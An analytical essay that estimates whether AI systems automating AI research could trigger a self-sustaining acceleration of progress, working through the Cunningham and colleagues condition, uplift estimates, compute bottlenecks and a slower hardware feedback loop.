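Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as C = e^ECI, where ECI is the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 1% rise in C is then a rise of about 0.01 points. Their condition multiplies three terms:

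(returns to research) × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

The condition follows from the growth rate, R^λ × A^(−β). A 1% rise in A lowers this rate by β% because the remaining problems are harder. The same rise in A also makes AI more capable, which raises effort, R, by x% and the growth rate by λx%. Growth speeds up if λx > β, or equivalently (λ/β) × x > 1, where x is the product of the condition's second and third terms.

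Cunningham and colleagues use returns of 1 for the first term. For the third, they use 6.5, the slope of their plot of ECI scores against the logarithm of training compute. Doubling algorithmic efficiency therefore adds 6.5 × ln(2), or 4.5 points. With returns of 1, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort for growth to keep its pace, and more than double it for growth to accelerate. The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per ECI point.

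They have almost no direct evidence for the second term, so they estimate it roughly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's researchers later reported a fourfold uplift. If those 16 points raised effort fourfold, each raised it by about 9%, because 1.09^16 is about 4. That is below 15%, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration. But they think the figure is rising. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

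### Testing the 15% threshold

The threshold has a simpler interpretation. Multiplying the returns to research by 6.5 gives the number of ECI points that better algorithms add each year, divided by the growth rate of effort. The threshold is the inverse of this:

threshold = growth rate of effort / ECI points per year from algorithms.

If both efficiency and effort triple, effort grows at a logarithmic rate of 1.10 a year and algorithms add 7.1 points, which gives 15%.

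This allows a check of the threshold against the index. By Ho, Denain and colleagues' figures, algorithms supply about 55% of the growth in frontier capability. Before April 2024, the record rose by 8.3 points a year, so algorithms would have added 4.5 points a year, and the threshold would have been 24%. At the later pace of 15.5 points a year, algorithms would add 8.5 points, and the threshold would be 13%. But effort probably grew faster in the later period too, which would raise the threshold again.

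The growth rate of effort is uncertain because the companies don't publish how they divide their research budgets. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental compute each triple every year, and they leave out the compute used to run AI systems as researchers. Leaving this out was reasonable for the years covered by their estimate of algorithmic progress, but it may no longer be. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

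The calculation also assumes balanced growth, in which efficiency grows at a constant rate, because the ratio of the two growth rates equals λ/β only in that case. In the earlier example where AI tools double effort again every year, effort grows sixfold in the first year but efficiency grows only 4.1-fold. Dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of effort would give estimated returns of 0.8, although the true value is 1. If AI has recently begun to speed up research, estimates from current data would therefore understate the returns and overstate the threshold.

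The elasticity of 6.5 is with respect to training compute, but the condition uses the elasticity with respect to algorithmic efficiency. The two are equal if only the product of compute and efficiency matters. That assumption fails for scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit depends on the size of the training run.

### Testing the 9% estimate

The estimate of 9% has more obvious problems. It combines the ECI score of one model, Opus 4.8, with a survey about another, Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues also deliberately take the survey at face value, as a generous case. With an uplift of 1.6 instead of 4, each point would add only 3%.

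METR's survey of technical workers gives a similar result. The gain they reported in the value of their work grew about 1.5-fold between March 2025 and March 2026. If the frontier rose by about 14 ECI points in that year, each point increased the reported gain by about 3%.

An uplift also applies to labour, but the condition is about all research effort. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for labour, a fourfold uplift multiplies total research effort by 2.1, or 5% per point.

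All these corrections lower the estimate, but averaging over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the first eight points raised effort by a factor of 1.25 and the last eight by a factor of 3.2, the average would still be 9%, but each recent point would have added almost 16%, which is above the threshold. Uplift per point has probably risen, since early models hardly helped researchers. Estimating the current value would require comparing two recent models whose scores differ by only a few points, ideally in a randomised trial at an AI company.

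On this evidence, the condition was probably not met on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, and it was missed by a wider margin than the comparison of 9% with 15% implies. The evidence is much less informative about the newest models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also conclude that AI research has not reached the threshold, but that newer systems are likely approaching it.

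### If AI did all the research

The condition becomes simpler if AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed number of chips. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers, or makes the existing ones correspondingly better. Research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, so acceleration depends only on whether the returns to research are greater than 1.

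Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, twice as many as before, the two researchers also need two months, and progress continues at the same pace. Progress slows down if the doubling takes six papers, which they need three months to write, and speeds up if it takes three, which they can write in a month and a half.

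Estimates of the returns are mostly above 1 but very uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, with 90% intervals that together span 0.4 to 3.2. If the average of those central values held after full automation and no other bottlenecks appeared, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. Progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

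These estimates may be too high for a world with fixed chips, because they come from years when experimental compute was growing quickly. Some improvements attributed to researchers may have needed the extra compute. Eth and Davidson lower their estimate from 1–4 to 0.5–2 for this reason. The estimates may also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after the main training run, and a more capable AI researcher might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

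An intermediate stage is harder to model because AI does some research tasks and people do the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes efficiency gains, which let the same chips do more AI research, from capability gains, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. If research requires every task to be done, running more copies of the same system soon stops helping, and further acceleration has to come from AI taking over more of the tasks.

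### Whether compute would hold research back

The strongest objection to a self-sustaining acceleration in software is that ideas need testing, and tests use chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute, using changes in their relative prices. A company that can easily swap one for the other should buy much more of whichever becomes relatively cheaper.

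Their answer depends on what counts as an experiment. If a laboratory's experimental compute and largest training run both grow fourfold, the laboratory can run four times as many experiments of last year's size. But if an experiment must be, say, a tenth the size of the largest run to be informative, the laboratory can run no more experiments than before.

Whitfill and Wu find that labour and compute are strong substitutes in their baseline model, which doesn't assume that experiments grow with the frontier. In their alternative model, which makes that assumption, the elasticity of substitution is close to zero, and more labour without more compute achieves almost nothing. They had to construct their measures of compute and wages from limited data. Cunningham and his co-authors, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

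Eth and Davidson offer several replies. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run and stop a run once the result is clear. They could work more on prompting and on the software around a model, which needs little compute. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

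The first reply fails if experiments have to grow in step with frontier training runs. Chan and colleagues point out that a better algorithm lowers the cost of experiments and of the frontier run by the same proportion, so companies would use it to train a more capable model and would still need experiments as large as before.

The reply about small experiments is stronger, but GPT-4 is imperfect evidence for it, because predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than finding which new method will perform best there. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the inventions that mattered most at the frontier saved much less compute in small models, so a laboratory that tested only small models might have underrated them. Chan and colleagues think better extrapolation methods could plausibly be found, but regard the question as open.

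Scale dependence could also block progress more directly. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give the extreme example

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company buys more chips.

They also suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best in large models because companies kept buying more compute and rewarded them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, since there has been little incentive to look for them at the frontier.

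Training time is another constraint, because the largest runs can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson argue that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. That would slow the feedback loop but not stop it.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports AI researchers' views on what would happen if AI supplied abundant research labour. They expected experimental compute to be a bottleneck but still thought that progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast. Even a twofold speedup would be large by historical standards.

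An experiment that gave teams random amounts of labour and compute would help to settle the dispute. As an easier first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Under Redwood Research's formula, doubling the researchers would multiply progress by 1.46, doubling compute by 1.37, and doubling both by 2. If labour and compute can't replace each other at all, doubling only one would add almost no progress.

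### A strong but slow loop in hardware

Returns to research appear to be higher in hardware than in software. Forethought cites estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending produced about seven halvings of the cost of computing over the long run, and about five for GPUs between 2006 and 2022. Both estimates may be too high. They also include spending on equipment, not just people, so AI labour could replace only part of that research effort.

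Even so, the loop could be strong. Suppose AI did all the research labour in chipmaking, and labour made up 30% of research effort. If computing became 1% cheaper, the same money would buy 1% more AI labour, which would raise research effort by 0.3%. With returns of 5, this would eventually make computing a further 1.5% cheaper, more than the original 1%.

A better model can help with research almost immediately, but a better chip takes much longer. Google's chips took between 19 and 36 months from the end of design to their announcement for cloud customers. A manufacturer then has to produce enough of a new chip to change how much AI labour the industry can run.

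If each round of the loop makes progress 20% faster and takes four months, progress is 73% faster after a year. If each round takes three years instead, progress is only about 6% faster after one year. AI can shorten the design stage, but engineers can only learn whether a new manufacturing process works by making chips with it. Robots might eventually speed up the physical work, and Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both hardware and software research leads to explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. For the next few years, though, AI is much more likely to noticeably speed up progress in algorithms than in chips.

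### Acceleration without a self-sustaining loop

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency leads to enough extra research for another 0.3% gain, which leads to a further 0.09%, and so on. The total approaches 1%/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43%, so efficiency eventually grows about 43% faster than it would with the same staff and experimental compute but no AI tools.

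The next table applies this to the estimates of how much research effort each ECI point adds, using returns of 1 and an elasticity of 6.5. The loop's strength is the product of the three terms in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

| Extra research effort per ECI point | Strength of the loop | Eventual growth rate compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.20 | 1.25 times |
| 5% | 0.31 | 1.4 times |
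| 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| Over 15% | Over 1 | Keeps rising |

All three estimates fall short of the threshold, but each implies some acceleration from AI, and the highest would more than double the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. The table leaves out growth in training compute, which also makes AI systems better at research. However, growth would take years to approach these rates, and would do so only if each new ECI point kept adding the same percentage to research effort. If labour can't replace compute, that percentage would fall as AI labour grew.

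Progress could also be fast after full automation even if it gradually slowed. Forethought considers returns of 0.7, well below the threshold, with software that at first becomes twice as good in a month. Each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last, but software would still become about 30 times better in a little under a year. That may be similar to how fast AI improves today, when more and better chips also contribute.

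Forecasters considered an acceleration of this size possible but unlikely. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 8%. Under Redwood Research's assumptions, AI tools would need to provide an uplift of about 12 to triple the pace of progress without more compute. Larger training runs also increase effective compute, so more spending could produce part of the acceleration. The forecasts are more than a year old and predate the coding agents of 2026, so they are a weak guide to what the same people would predict now.
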